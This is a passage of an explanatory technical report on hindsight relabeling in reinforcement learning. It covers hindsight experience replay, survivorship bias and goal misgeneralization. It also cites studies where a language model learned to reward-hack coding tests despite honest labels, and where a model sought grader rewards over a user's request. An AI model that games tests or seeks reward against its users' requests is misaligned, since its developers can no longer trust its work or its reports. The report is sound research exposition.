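# Hindsight and self-generated relabeling: when it changes what a trained model pursues

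## What relabeling is, and three ways it could change what a model pursues

Relabeling is a family of methods for training machine-learning models. A model attempts a task, an editor (a person, a program or another model) uses the outcome to change the record of the attempt, and the changed record becomes a training example. The change can turn a record of failure at one task into an example of success at another, which makes the method attractive where successes are scarce. Robotics researchers have used it for about a decade, and developers of language models now use several related methods, some of which aren't called relabeling. The side effects are harder to see, because the model learns from records of things nobody asked it to do and may end up pursuing something its developers didn't intend.

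A policy is the rule that maps a situation to an action. In this report it is always a neural network. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. A reward is a number that scores what the policy did. In the simplest setup, it is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-reward behaviour more likely.

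Pass-or-fail rewards can stop a model from learning on hard tasks. This can happen in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models on problems with checkable answers. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same problem and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, $A_j = r_j - \bar r$. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. If every answer fails, every reward equals the average of 0, so the weights do not change. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four answers while training a nine-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. All four answers were wrong in 54.75% of the groups. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses "dead zone" for problems with a success rate near zero, where more sampling hardly helps.

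Failures can still be useful for training. Nie and colleagues also tried a fixed scoring rule, +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one regardless of how the rest of the group did, and accuracy after training was 73.8%, against 28.4% with the group average. Using groups of eight instead of four also recovered most of the lost accuracy. So part of the waste comes from the scoring rule. But the learner still finds out only what to avoid from a wrong answer, and the average update from all-wrong groups shrinks as the chance of success approaches zero. Relabeling gives the learner something more specific, an example of success at some task.

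### The loop, and five things to edit

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. When told to put the green container in the bowl, the robot puts a roll of tape in the bowl instead. This fails the original instruction but would be a perfect response to "put the tape in the bowl".

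Their training loop has the same basic structure as nearly all these methods. The robot makes a group of attempts at the commanded instruction. If most fail, a separate vision-language model reviews the video of one failure and decides whether anything meaningful happened. If so, it writes a new instruction that fits what happened. A second query then scores every attempt in the group against the new instruction, with a middle score for unclear cases. The robot trains on the original and relabeled groups together. On a physical arm, success at the commanded task rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% without relabeling.

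The arm made its movements under an instruction about the container, but training on such a record treats them as a response to an instruction about the tape. Learning the value of actions from data produced by a different policy, or by the same policy under another goal, is called off-policy learning. It is possible here because the goal affects which actions the policy takes but not how the world responds to them. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) builds its method on this fact. Its policies are goal-conditioned, meaning that they receive the goal as input alongside the current situation.

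Other methods drop the reward at this stage and use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the network to make a target output more likely for a given input. A relabeled record serves as a demonstration to copy, on the assumption that the model's actions were a good way to get the result they produced.

The methods differ mainly in which part of the record the editor touches:

- The goal. Where a goal is something like a target position, the editor swaps the commanded goal for one the attempt achieved. Hindsight experience replay does this and recomputes the reward.
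- The instruction. The same swap in ordinary language needs more judgment. *AgentHER* (2026), which relabels failed runs of language-model agents, accepts a new instruction only if the observations in the run support every factual claim it implies and two independent model judges are confident that the run is a success at it.
- The rationale, the written reasoning before an answer. In the method known as STaR, the model writes reasoning with the correct answer in view and then trains on it with the answer hidden. This can cost something: for one model in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), training on reasoning written with sight of the answer gave a score of 82.4, against 89.7 for reasoning written without it.
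- The set of examples kept. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples several answers, throws away those that fail a check and trains on the rest. No single record changes, but the collection does.
- The prompt. The model produces an output under one prompt, and training pairs that output with another. Developers do this on purpose to build a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation) into the weights, as *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) does with medical and safety prompts.

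### A shifted optimum, uneven coverage, a new default

The intended objective is what the developers want the trained model to achieve on the tasks it will face. Relabeling can lead a model away from this objective in three ways, which require different remedies.

One possibility is that relabeling shifts the optimum of training away from the intended objective, so that even a perfect learner with unlimited data learns the wrong policy. Suppose a machine has two buttons. The left one turns on a red light 80% of the time and a blue light otherwise, and the right one does the reverse. The best policy presses left when asked for red and right when asked for blue, and it succeeds 80% of the time. If we then relabel each of its presses with the light that came on, and train the policy to copy the presses under their new labels, it gets worse. When the two requests are equally common, a fifth of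 the presses labeled "red" are of the right button. The retrained policy therefore presses right a fifth of the time when asked for red, and its success rate drops to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%.

Every label in that example is true, and the training followed its formula exactly. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with two tasks and a continuous range of actions, where copying relabeled experience lowers reward by about 13%. A bigger network or a larger dataset does not fix the problem, because it comes from the data distribution.

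Relabeling also covers tasks unevenly, because the relabeled tasks are whatever the model happened to do, and those are mostly easy or frequent ones. This doesn't always stop the model from learning a harder task. When Xu and colleagues commanded their simulated robot to close a microwave, it never succeeded at first, and the relabeled instructions included pulling the door open. Its success rate at closing the microwave still reached 60% by the sixtieth training step, while plain GRPO stayed at zero. But the commanded task remained in the training objective throughout, and I suspect that matters a good deal.

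Training on some tasks can also ruin performance on others. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to imitate one of two characters at random. One answers multiple-choice questions correctly when they carry the label A and refuses when they carry the label B; the other does the opposite. Reinforcement learning on A-labeled questions alone raised accuracy under label A from 0.40 to 0.63 and cut accuracy on the same questions under label B from 0.40 to zero. The model could still answer the questions, but training had selected the character that refuses under label B. The researchers built the model to fail this way, so the result shows that such a failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

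Relabeling could also give a model a new default, a tendency it shows when no one asks for it. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* used coding problems with one incorrect test each. A reward hack satisfies the checker without doing the intended task, here by writing a special case to pass the incorrect test. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions under a prompt that encouraged hacking. The experimenters kept only the honest solutions and trained the model on them without that prompt. The model then hacked *more* on new problems of the same kind. When they kept the prompt, training on the model's honest solutions made it hack less. The paper suggests that the honest solutions came with reasoning preoccupied with passing tests, and that training taught the model to reason this way under a neutral prompt. The experiment covered only one coding setting and 146 training examples, but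 the result is hard to explain by bad labels or a gap in coverage.

What a model does by default is also different from what it can be prompted to do. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports on models trained on insecure code with a system prompt describing a malicious assistant. Without a system prompt, these models rarely show the broader bad behaviour that such training can cause, but telling them "You are evil" brings it back fairly easily.

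### What "pursues" can mean

A network's aims aren't written down in a form we can read, so any claim about what it pursues has to rest on a test. The obvious test is to command a goal and count how often the network achieves it. A more demanding test takes two goals that always agreed in training, puts the network in situations where they call for different behaviour, and checks which goal it follows.

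The standard illustration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game in which the player starts at the left and dodges enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which was always at the far right end of the level during training. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but generally ignored the coin.

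This is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them toward the wrong goal. If the agent had fallen into the first pit, that would have been an ordinary capability failure. The reward was also correct, since the agent received it for collecting coins and for nothing else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralization on these grounds from goal misspecification, where the goal that developers or users supply is an imperfect stand-in for the one they intend.

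Success rates can be very misleading here, because an agent that is simply heading right may run into the coin on the way. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.50%. Much of the agent's apparent success is therefore not evidence that it had half-learned to pursue the coin.

To test whether the agent was heading right or aiming for the wall at the end, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. Two components of the same agent had therefore learned different proxies, and neither proxy was the coin.

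Training in situations where the proxy fails prevents this. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and in a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough. But in a maze version, the agent kept using the corner as a guide to the reward until the region where the reward could appear was quite large. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that if the share of training situations that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the tolerated shortfall from optimal reward, then some policy within that tolerance pursues the proxy. The theorem does not show whether training will find that policy.

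If a run ended at the coin, at the far right, an editor can truthfully label it "get the coin" or "go right". Relabeling that run any number of times will not separate the two goals, because that requires a different run in which the coin is not at the far right.

A single model may also pursue more than one goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network from the maze experiments that sometimes went to the cheese, which had carried the reward, and sometimes to the corner where the cheese had been during training. Three distances measured in the maze predicted which it would do with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The network seems to have several goals and to switch between them depending on the maze's layout.

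### Goals in the input and goals in the weights

The CoinRun agent's only input was the screen. It had no separate input for a goal, so no command could have sent it after the coin. Its weights determined what it pursued, and changing that takes more training or directly altering the network. Goals held in the weights can be consistent and lasting. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, some in two successive stages with different targets, and then offered them pairs of objects. A single score per object correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage also persisted through a second stage that did not reward them.

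A goal-conditioned policy, by contrast, receives its goal anew in each episode, so in theory a new command should produce new behaviour. Changing the goal in a record teaches the network what to do *given* that goal, without giving it a reason to favour that goal under other commands. If the prompt is removed instead, training leaves the instruction's effects in the weights, where a later user can neither see nor delete them. Language models have both kinds of goal, requests in the prompt and dispositions from training, and the two can conflict. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answered 4 when its prompt contained a request for a random odd number next to a stray block of text about a grader that rewards even ones.

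A network that receives a goal as input may not use it. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) studies policies that learn from records relabeled with states the agent reached later. It measures the usefulness of such a label by the conditional mutual information $I(A;G\mid S)$, which is how much the goal $G$ reveals about the action $A$ once the current state $S$ is known. Under the paper's assumptions, this quantity never rises as the label comes from further in the future. For example, a robot can place three objects in up to six orders, all ending in the same arrangement, so the final arrangement reveals little about which object to pick up first.

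Policies that had learned by imitation from distant labels did much worse even when their goals were nearby. Zhou and colleagues tested this by giving all the trained policies nearby subgoals from a perfect planner, so that the test was equally easy for each. The imitating policies' actions had become less sensitive to the goal and more sensitive to the current state. As the goal loses influence, such a policy increasingly takes the actions that were most common in the data for that state. Policies trained with reinforcement learning did better, though how much better depended on the algorithm.

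## Hindsight experience replay: new goals, rechecked rewards

Hindsight experience replay (HER) changes the goal in a stored record and recomputes the reward with the same success test that applies when someone commands the new goal. The relabeled record is therefore a correct record of a different task. In some environments, relabeling doesn't change the best policy for any goal, but in others it does, for example by teaching a robot to run red lights.

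### The algorithm

Andrychowicz and colleagues designed HER for tasks where a near miss gets no more reward than any other miss. It needs a yes-or-no test for each goal, such as whether a box is within 7 cm of a given point. The test determines the reward, which is −1 for each step that leaves the goal unmet and 0 for each step that meets it. HER also needs a way to find a goal that any given state satisfies. This is easy for a box on a table, because the goal can be the box's current position.

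A round of training has five steps:

1. The program draws a starting state and a goal $g$.
2. At each moment $t$, the policy receives the state $s_t$ together with $g$ and picks an action $a_t$, with some randomness so that it tries new things. The environment moves to $s_{t+1}$.
3. After the episode, the program goes back over every step, computes the reward $r_t$ for $g$, and stores the transition $(s_t, g, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$ in the replay buffer, a large memory of past steps.
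4. For each of these steps it also picks one or more replay goals $g'$, usually goals that the episode achieved. It computes the reward $r'_t$ for $g'$ and stores another copy, $(s_t, g', a_t, r'_t, s_{t+1})$.
5. It draws random batches of transitions from the buffer and uses them to update the network.

Only step 4 is new. The rest is ordinary off-policy reinforcement learning with the goal as an extra input.

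The simplest strategy for choosing a replay goal, "final", uses whatever the last state of the episode achieved. The "future" strategy uses $k$ random states that came after the step being replayed. "Episode" draws $k$ states from anywhere in the same episode, and "random" draws them from everything the agent has seen during training.

Suppose the state is a row of three bits and each action flips one of them. The episode starts at 000 with the goal 110. The policy flips the third bit and then the first, which changes the state to 001 and then 101. Both steps earn −1 under the commanded goal. Under the "final" strategy, the program stores both steps again with the final state, 101, as the goal, and now the first earns −1 and the second earns 0. The buffer now contains a success, and its reward is accurate because flipping the first bit of 001 produces 101.

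The network learns from these records by estimating $Q(s,a,g)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible toward $g$. For each stored transition, training moves this estimate toward the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a', g),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 (0.98 in the robot experiments) that discounts later rewards. Suppose that the three-bit episode ends once it meets its goal. Then the estimate for flipping the first bit of 001, given the goal 101, moves toward 0. Once it gets there, the estimate for the step before it moves toward −1, the cost of being one step further away. Credit passes backward along the path in this way. The target doesn't depend on why the policy took the action, only on what happened next, and so a record made under one goal can serve for another.

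### Fifty bits and a robot arm

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested HER on longer rows of bits, with random starting and target rows. They used a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm that trains a neural network on targets like the one above. Without HER, the DQN could solve the puzzle only up to 13 bits, which allow 8,192 different rows. With HER, it easily solved puzzles of up to 50 bits, which allow about $10^{15}$. The network can have visited only a tiny fraction of those rows, so it must have generalized to goals it had never reached. The puzzle makes this generalization easier, since the right move is always to flip a bit that differs from the target. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states could not have replaced HER, because there are too many states to explore.

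The main experiments used a simulated arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. The arm had to push a box to a point on a table, hit a puck so it slid to a target beyond the arm's reach, or pick up a box and move it to a point in the air. An attempt succeeded if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or within 20 cm for sliding. Over five training runs per method, the base algorithm (DDPG, a relative of DQN for continuous movements) solved none of the three tasks. Adding a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states led to some progress on sliding but none on the other tasks. With HER, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly.

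The replay strategy mattered most for sliding, which only "future" solved almost perfectly. The "random" strategy fell short even on pushing and pick-and-place, where the other three did well. "Future" did best with four or eight replay goals per step, and results got worse above eight. The paper attributes this decline to a shortage of records that still carry the commanded goal, which make up only one in nine stored records at eight replay goals.

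The researchers then put the pick-and-place policy on a physical arm without further training, and it succeeded in two of five trials. The failures came from small errors in the camera's estimate of the box position, not from relabeling, because the policy had trained on exact positions. After the researchers retrained it in simulation with random errors of about 1 cm added to the box positions, it succeeded in all five trials, though that is a tiny sample.

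### Why the objective can survive

HER can replace the goal in a record without harm mainly because the goal affects only the arm's actions, not how the box responds to them, so the recorded physics stays correct.

The other reason is that the reward is recomputed, so an action that fails the new goal as well as the old one still earns −1 in both copies. Outcome-conditioned imitation copies the recorded actions under their new labels without this check. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) points out that it also makes no explicit use of the failure to reach the original goal.

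HER also leaves the success test unchanged, because its extra training signal comes from extra goals. A more familiar way to deal with scarce rewards is to give partial credit, for instance for moving the box closer to the target. This replaces the success test with a different quantity, which training then optimizes. When Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several simple rewards of this kind, the arm failed all three tasks, with or without HER. In some runs it learned not to touch the box at all, because a clumsy push usually moves the box the wrong way and lowers the reward.

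*Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) proves that the best policy stays the same under HER when the environment is deterministic, that is, when a state and an action completely determine the next state. The theorem also requires that every state be reachable from every other, and its formal version requires that exploration give every action a nonzero probability. Under these conditions, HER is unbiased, meaning that its average update is the correct step toward the target values implied by the environment's true dynamics. If the number of states is finite, the learning process has only one fixed point, the true $Q$.

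The proof depends on what the replay goal $g'$ reveals about the next state. HER picks $g'$ by looking at what happened after the action, so $g'$ carries information about that state. In general this is a problem, because the learner must estimate how often each next state occurs, and choosing goals this way gives it a biased sample. In a deterministic environment, only one next state is possible after a given state and action, so $g'$ adds no information about it and the selection introduces no bias.

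The theorem does not rule out a milder effect. The step is correct under a weighting of errors in which each combination of state, action and goal counts in proportion to how often it appears in training. A learner with a separate table entry for every combination can get them all right, whatever the weighting. A neural network uses the same parameters for all of them, so it has to compromise, and it will favour goals that the agent often achieves. HER can therefore have the right optimum and still produce a network that is much better at some goals than others.

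### When luck counts as skill

Blier and Ollivier also built an environment where HER goes wrong. They added one action to an arbitrary finite environment, a jump that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there permanently. Jumping is a poor way to reach any particular state, but HER relabels each jump with the state where the agent landed, so every jump counts as a complete success. They proved that if HER's value estimates settle, the estimate for jumping is too high for every goal and from every state where the agent can still move. In their experiment, on a four-dimensional space with this action available, HER failed to learn the task.

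An example with one-step episodes shows the size of the error. People command each of ten goals equally often. The agent can jump, which lands it on one of the ten at random. For each goal it also has a careful action, which reaches that goal 30% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it started. A success scores 1 and a failure scores 0. The program stores each attempt twice, once under the commanded goal and once under whatever outcome the agent reached.

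Suppose the agent tries jumping 100 times under each command, 1,000 times in all. It tries the careful action for goal 3 only under that goal's command, also 100 times. The records labeled "goal 3" are then as follows.

| Action | Records with the original command | Successes among them | Relabeled copies, all successes | Score | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 100 | 10 | 100 | 110/200 = 0.55 | 0.10 |
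| Careful action | 100 | 30 | 30 | 60/130 = 0.46 | 0.30 |

Training favors the jump, although it's only a third as likely to work. Its relabeled successes come from all ten commands, since a jump made in pursuit of goal 7 sometimes lands on goal 3, and its failures under those other commands never count against it for goal 3. The careful action's relabeled successes come only from its own attempts. The copies of its 70 failures are labeled "starting position", so they don't affect goal 3.

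More generally, let $p$ be the chance that an action reaches the goal, and let $m$ be the number of times the agent takes the action under any command for each time it takes it under this one. Then the score is

$$\frac{p(1+m)}{1+mp}.$$

The formula gives 0 when $p=0$ and 1 when $p=1$, which matches Blier and Ollivier's deterministic case. For values of $p$ between 0 and 1, the score is always too high, and the error grows with $m$. So HER favours actions that have uncertain outcomes and that the agent takes regardless of the command. This preference also sustains itself, because if the agent starts to jump every time, $m$ for the jump is still 10 and its score is still 0.55, even though the success rate has fallen from 30% to 10%.

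Chance alone doesn't always reverse the ranking. On the two-button machine, where the left button gives red 80% of the time and the right one 20%, copying relabeled presses cut the success rate to 68%. If HER instead scores the buttons using data from a policy that presses the better button 90% of the time and the other one 10%, the left button scores 0.89 for the goal "red" and the right one 0.73. Both scores are too high, but their order is correct, so an agent that picks the higher-scoring button still succeeds 80% of the time. Without any exploration, the order flips, because every record of the right button under the label "red" is a relabeled success, which gives that button a score of 1. The failures that would correct this score appear only if the agent sometimes presses the right-hand button when the command is red.

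In longer tasks, the same error makes an agent underestimate danger. Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022) call this survivorship bias in *USHER*. If an accident can stop a robot before it reaches a place, HER will choose that place as a replay goal only on runs where the accident didn't happen. The researchers built a small grid in which the short route to the goal crossed a patch with a 75% chance of stopping the robot. Ordinary Q-learning learned to take the long route, while HER took the short one. In a driving simulation with a traffic light, HER learned to run the red light.

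This robot still has the same goal, since it heads for the place it was told to go, but its estimate of the odds has changed. A success rate doesn't always show whether the goal or the estimate has changed. An agent that jumps at random under every command behaves as though it had no goal, even though its network receives the command and its training used the correct success test throughout.

### Corrections and their price

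Schramm and colleagues worked out how far relabeling distorts the record. Every term in their formula except the last also depends on the commanded goal and the time remaining; without these, it reads

$$P(s' \mid s, a, g') = \frac{P(g' \mid s')}{P(g' \mid s, a)}\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

The left side is how often the next state $s'$ appears among records with the replay goal $g'$. The last term is how often $s'$ actually follows the action. The fraction is the probability that HER chooses $g'$ given $s'$, divided by the probability that it chooses $g'$ given only the state and the action. In the jump example, the true probability of landing on goal 3 is 0.1, and the fraction is 1/0.1, or 10. Their product is 1, so every copy relabeled with goal 3 contains a jump that landed there.

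This is Bayes' rule, but it is easy to get wrong. An earlier method, Bias-Corrected HER, relies on the assumption that the next state is independent of the goal in the record. That holds for the commanded goal, which the program picks before anything happens. Schramm and colleagues argue that it fails for a replay goal, which HER picks based on the outcome, and that the earlier derivation is therefore incorrect.

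The obvious repair, weighting each record by the inverse of the fraction, makes over-represented outcomes count for less but can't restore outcomes that are missing altogether. Jumps that missed goal 3, for example, never appear among the copies relabeled for goal 3. Schramm and colleagues therefore mix in some goals drawn uniformly from all possible goals, which supply the missing failures. With suitable weights, the average update is then correct again. To compute the weights, they train a second output of the network to estimate how likely each goal is to come up later in an episode.

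An agent trained with their method, USHER, waited at the red light. In a simulated task where a robot threw a ball at a target and wind blew the ball off course half the time, USHER succeeded 75% of the time and HER 55%. In a simulated navigation task with an unreliable short cut, the success rates were nearly 100% for USHER and about 50% for HER. On a physical robot, USHER succeeded in six of ten trials and HER in four of ten, which is too few trials to say much. USHER matched HER on three standard arm tasks without randomness, as expected from the theorem.

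USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update. Its weights also increase the variance of individual updates around the correct average, because a few records with very large weights can dominate a batch. Schramm and colleagues limit this by clipping the weights to a range from $1/(1+c)$ to $1+c$. Performance was best at $c \approx 0.3$, which keeps every weight between 0.77 and 1.3. The bias from clipping became negligible in most environments only when $c$ was above 1, so the best-performing version reintroduced some of the bias. The correctness proof assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the future. The ball-throwing task slightly violated this assumption, because the wind stayed fixed for a whole episode, but USHER still did well.

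Blier and Ollivier's own repair, δ-DQN, drops hindsight goals from most of the calculation. In a noisy, continuous space, the chance of hitting an exact point is zero, so they estimate a density: how much probability an action puts *near* each goal. In its simplest form, with a table in place of a network, each update has two parts:

$$q(s,a,\varphi(s)) \leftarrow q(s,a,\varphi(s)) + \eta$$

$$q(s,a,g) \leftarrow q(s,a,g) + \eta\,\bigl(\gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a',g) - q(s,a,g)\bigr)$$

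Here $\varphi(s)$ is the goal that the current state achieves and $\eta$ is the step size. The top line gives credit for the goal the agent is currently at, so it doesn't have to wait for the agent to reach a sampled goal by chance. The bottom line passes value back from the next state for a goal $g$ drawn independently of the outcome. Good and bad outcomes therefore enter at their natural rates, which removes the survivorship bias.

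δ-DQN learned the task with the jump-and-freeze action that had defeated HER. But it stopped learning once the space had more than about 15 dimensions, where HER still managed, and it never learned to push a box with a robot arm, which HER does easily. Blier and Ollivier give two reasons. The density has to be enormous near a goal and tiny elsewhere, and neural networks represent such a range badly. The updates also have high variance, because the program draws $g$ blindly, so value spreads slowly from one state to the next. Goals with a closer connection to the current state would help, but they see no obvious way to choose such goals without bringing the bias back. The connection between goal and outcome is what makes HER's records informative, and it is also where the bias comes from.

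A deterministic environment isn't a complete safeguard either. The theorem covers one-step updates, but some versions of HER speed up learning by adding up the recorded rewards over several steps. Wu and Chen (2023), in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, studied these versions in deterministic environments, where the survivorship problem can't arise, and still found bias. Suppose a robot passes within one step of a door on its way somewhere else, and the program relabels the record with the door as the goal. A five-step sum counts the four steps of walking away against the first action, although a robot heading for the door would have turned. Wu and Chen call the error that builds up on the way to the goal "shooting" bias. They call the error that builds up at the goal "shifting" bias, which arises because the robot should stay there but the old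 record shows it moving on. Reweighting can remove such errors in principle, but it usually increases variance. Their method instead favors the best of the recorded continuations, on the grounds that an old path that did better than the current policy is worth learning from.

### Easy goals first

Even where HER is unbiased, most of its training data are about goals chosen in hindsight, not the goals the policy was assigned. With four replay goals per step, hindsight goals account for 80% of the stored records. Early in training, these are goals that a nearly random policy can achieve. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe this as an "implicit curriculum": as the policy improves, it achieves harder goals, so the replay goals get harder without anyone planning the sequence.

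There is good evidence for this reading. HER helped a great deal even when the researchers commanded the same goal in every episode, so practice at unwanted goals carried over to the one they cared about. Learning was faster still when the commanded goal varied, and the researchers recommend training on several goals even if only one matters.

But this curriculum does not always lead to the commanded goals by itself. In the pick-and-place task, the targets were in the air, and an untrained arm almost never lifts a box, so nearly all the achieved goals would have been points on the table. At first, the researchers could train a policy for this task only by starting half the episodes from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. They later found this unnecessary if some of the commanded targets were on the table.

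*Bias-Reduced Hindsight Experience Replay with Virtual Goal Prioritization* (Manela and Biess, 2019) identified a worse case. If the arm never touches the box, every replay goal from that episode is the box's starting position, so every step counts as a success whatever the arm did. To illustrate the problem, Manela and Biess added an action to the bit-flipping puzzle that changes nothing and ends the game. Under HER, relabeled copies of that action always show a success.

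These records are true, because doing nothing does leave a box where it already is. They wouldn't harm a learner with a separate entry for each goal, but a network that generalizes across goals may come to rate doing nothing highly for other goals too. Manela and Biess's filter skips any relabeled copy whose goal was already met before the action. It's an easy fix, but it also discards records of holding an object still at its target, which some tasks require the learner to do.

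They also tried to steer the replay goals toward the commanded ones. Their program scores each achieved goal higher when more commanded goals lie near it, and more often selects goals that are still scarce in the buffer relative to their scores. In three simulated ball-throwing tasks, their changes raised the final success rate and reduced the practice needed. The scoring works only where objects start outside the region of possible targets. Otherwise the starting positions get the highest scores, which the method is meant to avoid.

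Relabeling also depends on what counts as achieving a goal. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) treats relabeling as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the task that a given behaviour would solve well. Relabeling with the state actually reached is then the right choice under a reward that is zero if the final state is the goal and minus infinity otherwise. This reward ignores time, energy and damage along the way, and the paper notes that it rarely matches the measure of success people care about. If the reward has no term for damage, a robot that knocks over a lamp on its way to the door still counts as a perfect example of reaching the door. Recomputing the reward applies the same success test to the new goal, so it also ignores whatever the designers left out of that test.

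### Unreachable goals and overlapping goals

HER's standard strategies draw replay goals from the same episode, so the network trains on goals the agent reached and those people commanded. It is rarely trained to recognize goals that can't be reached. This matters for agents that set their own intermediate targets. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies agents in which one network proposes targets and another estimates whether the agent can reach them.

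Their test game is a grid with lava, a monster, a sword and a shield. The agent needs both items to defeat the monster and can't put either down. Once it picks up the sword, it can't return to any state without the sword for the rest of the episode, which breaks the reachability condition in Blier and Ollivier's theorem. For one of the agents they tested, about 5% of the proposed targets were real states that the agent could no longer reach, and about 3% were states that could not exist at all. Those rates are low, but if an agent plans through a chain of targets, one bad target is enough to ruin the plan. Replay goals from later in the same episode never include such a target, so the agent's estimate for it is a guess.

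Zhao and colleagues addressed this with more relabeling, this time including goals the agent may not have reached in the episode. They took half of the replay targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter from the network that proposes targets. When a target is unreachable, repeated updates push its estimated distance toward infinity. Over 20 training runs per method, the agents made fewer plans through impossible states and did better on levels they had not seen. The targets from other episodes are a version of the "random" strategy, which had done worst on the robot arm. That strategy wastes practice when every goal is reachable, but it becomes useful when some goals are unreachable.

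Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *GCHR* that HER underuses its recorded experience. Relabeled records can recommend actions for reaching a goal from a given state only if a recorded path leads from that state to that goal. Their method also nudges the policy toward the actions it would take for *other* goals that the agent has visited, in the hope that some of those lie on the way. To justify this, they assume that all states satisfying the same goal can reach one another and give similar access to further goals. That is reasonable for a robot arm that can hold its hand at the same point in several postures. It would fail in the sword-and-shield game, where the agent may be carrying different things on two visits to the same square, which changes what it can do next.

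A further assumption is that each state achieves exactly one goal. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) point out that this suits goals that are coordinates but few others. A kitchen can be clean in many different states, and a single state can satisfy dozens of goals. They adapted the computer game Craftax, which generates a new world for every episode, into a test with 512 goals, such as holding five pieces of wood, standing next to a furnace or reaching a certain level of the dungeon. HER clearly improved the algorithm they added it to on a simpler version with 136 goals, but only marginally on the full version.

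They avoid choosing goals by updating the network's estimates for all 512 at once on every transition, including the many goals that the transition did nothing to achieve. Relabeling each record 512 times would be too slow, so they changed the network to take in only the state and output a value for every combination of goal and action. Training this way was 34% slower than training on a single goal and 264 times faster than relabeling one goal at a time.

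By Blier and Ollivier's reasoning, this should also remove the survivorship bias, although Matthews and colleagues don't present it as a correction. If every transition counts for every goal, a transition's outcome no longer affects which goals it counts for. In the ten-goal example, all 1,000 jumps, including the 100 successes, would count toward goal 3, giving the true score of 0.10.

The new all-goals network did well on hard goals but often did worse than the ordinary network on easy ones. Because it receives the command only at its last layer, it has to prepare for all 512 goals at every moment. Matthews and colleagues got the best results by training both networks together, so that the all-goals network could reach a difficult goal a few times and give the ordinary one some successes to learn from. For example, the ordinary network never managed to collect a piece of coal when it trained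 alone. When the two trained together, the all-goals network learned to do it early but remained poor at it, and the ordinary network then overtook it.

All of this requires a finite list of goals and a program that can check each one. In a maze with continuous positions, Matthews and colleagues had to lay a grid over the floor and round each goal to the nearest grid point. Instructions in ordinary language have no such list or ready-made test of success, so Xu and colleagues used a vision-language model.

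## Copying actions under relabeled goals

HER relabels a record and then estimates how valuable each action was. Outcome-conditioned imitation, a simpler family of methods, skips the estimates. It labels each recorded action with the outcome that followed and trains the policy to repeat the action when someone asks for that outcome. This turns reinforcement learning into supervised learning, which is more stable and needs less tuning. Zhou and colleagues still list this approach as one of two standard ways to learn goal-reaching from a fixed set of records. But when outcomes depend partly on chance, outcome-conditioned imitation can lead to the wrong policy, as on the two-button machine, and further rounds of training can make that policy worse.

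### Goals, returns and deadlines as labels

Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, call their version goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL). The agent attempts a commanded goal and the program records the run. For each pair of moments in the run, the program then stores the earlier state and action, with the later state as the goal and the number of steps between them, $h$, as a deadline. A run of 50 steps gives 1,225 such examples. The network trains on all of them by minimizing

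$$L(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t,\; g = s_{t+h},\; h)\bigr],$$

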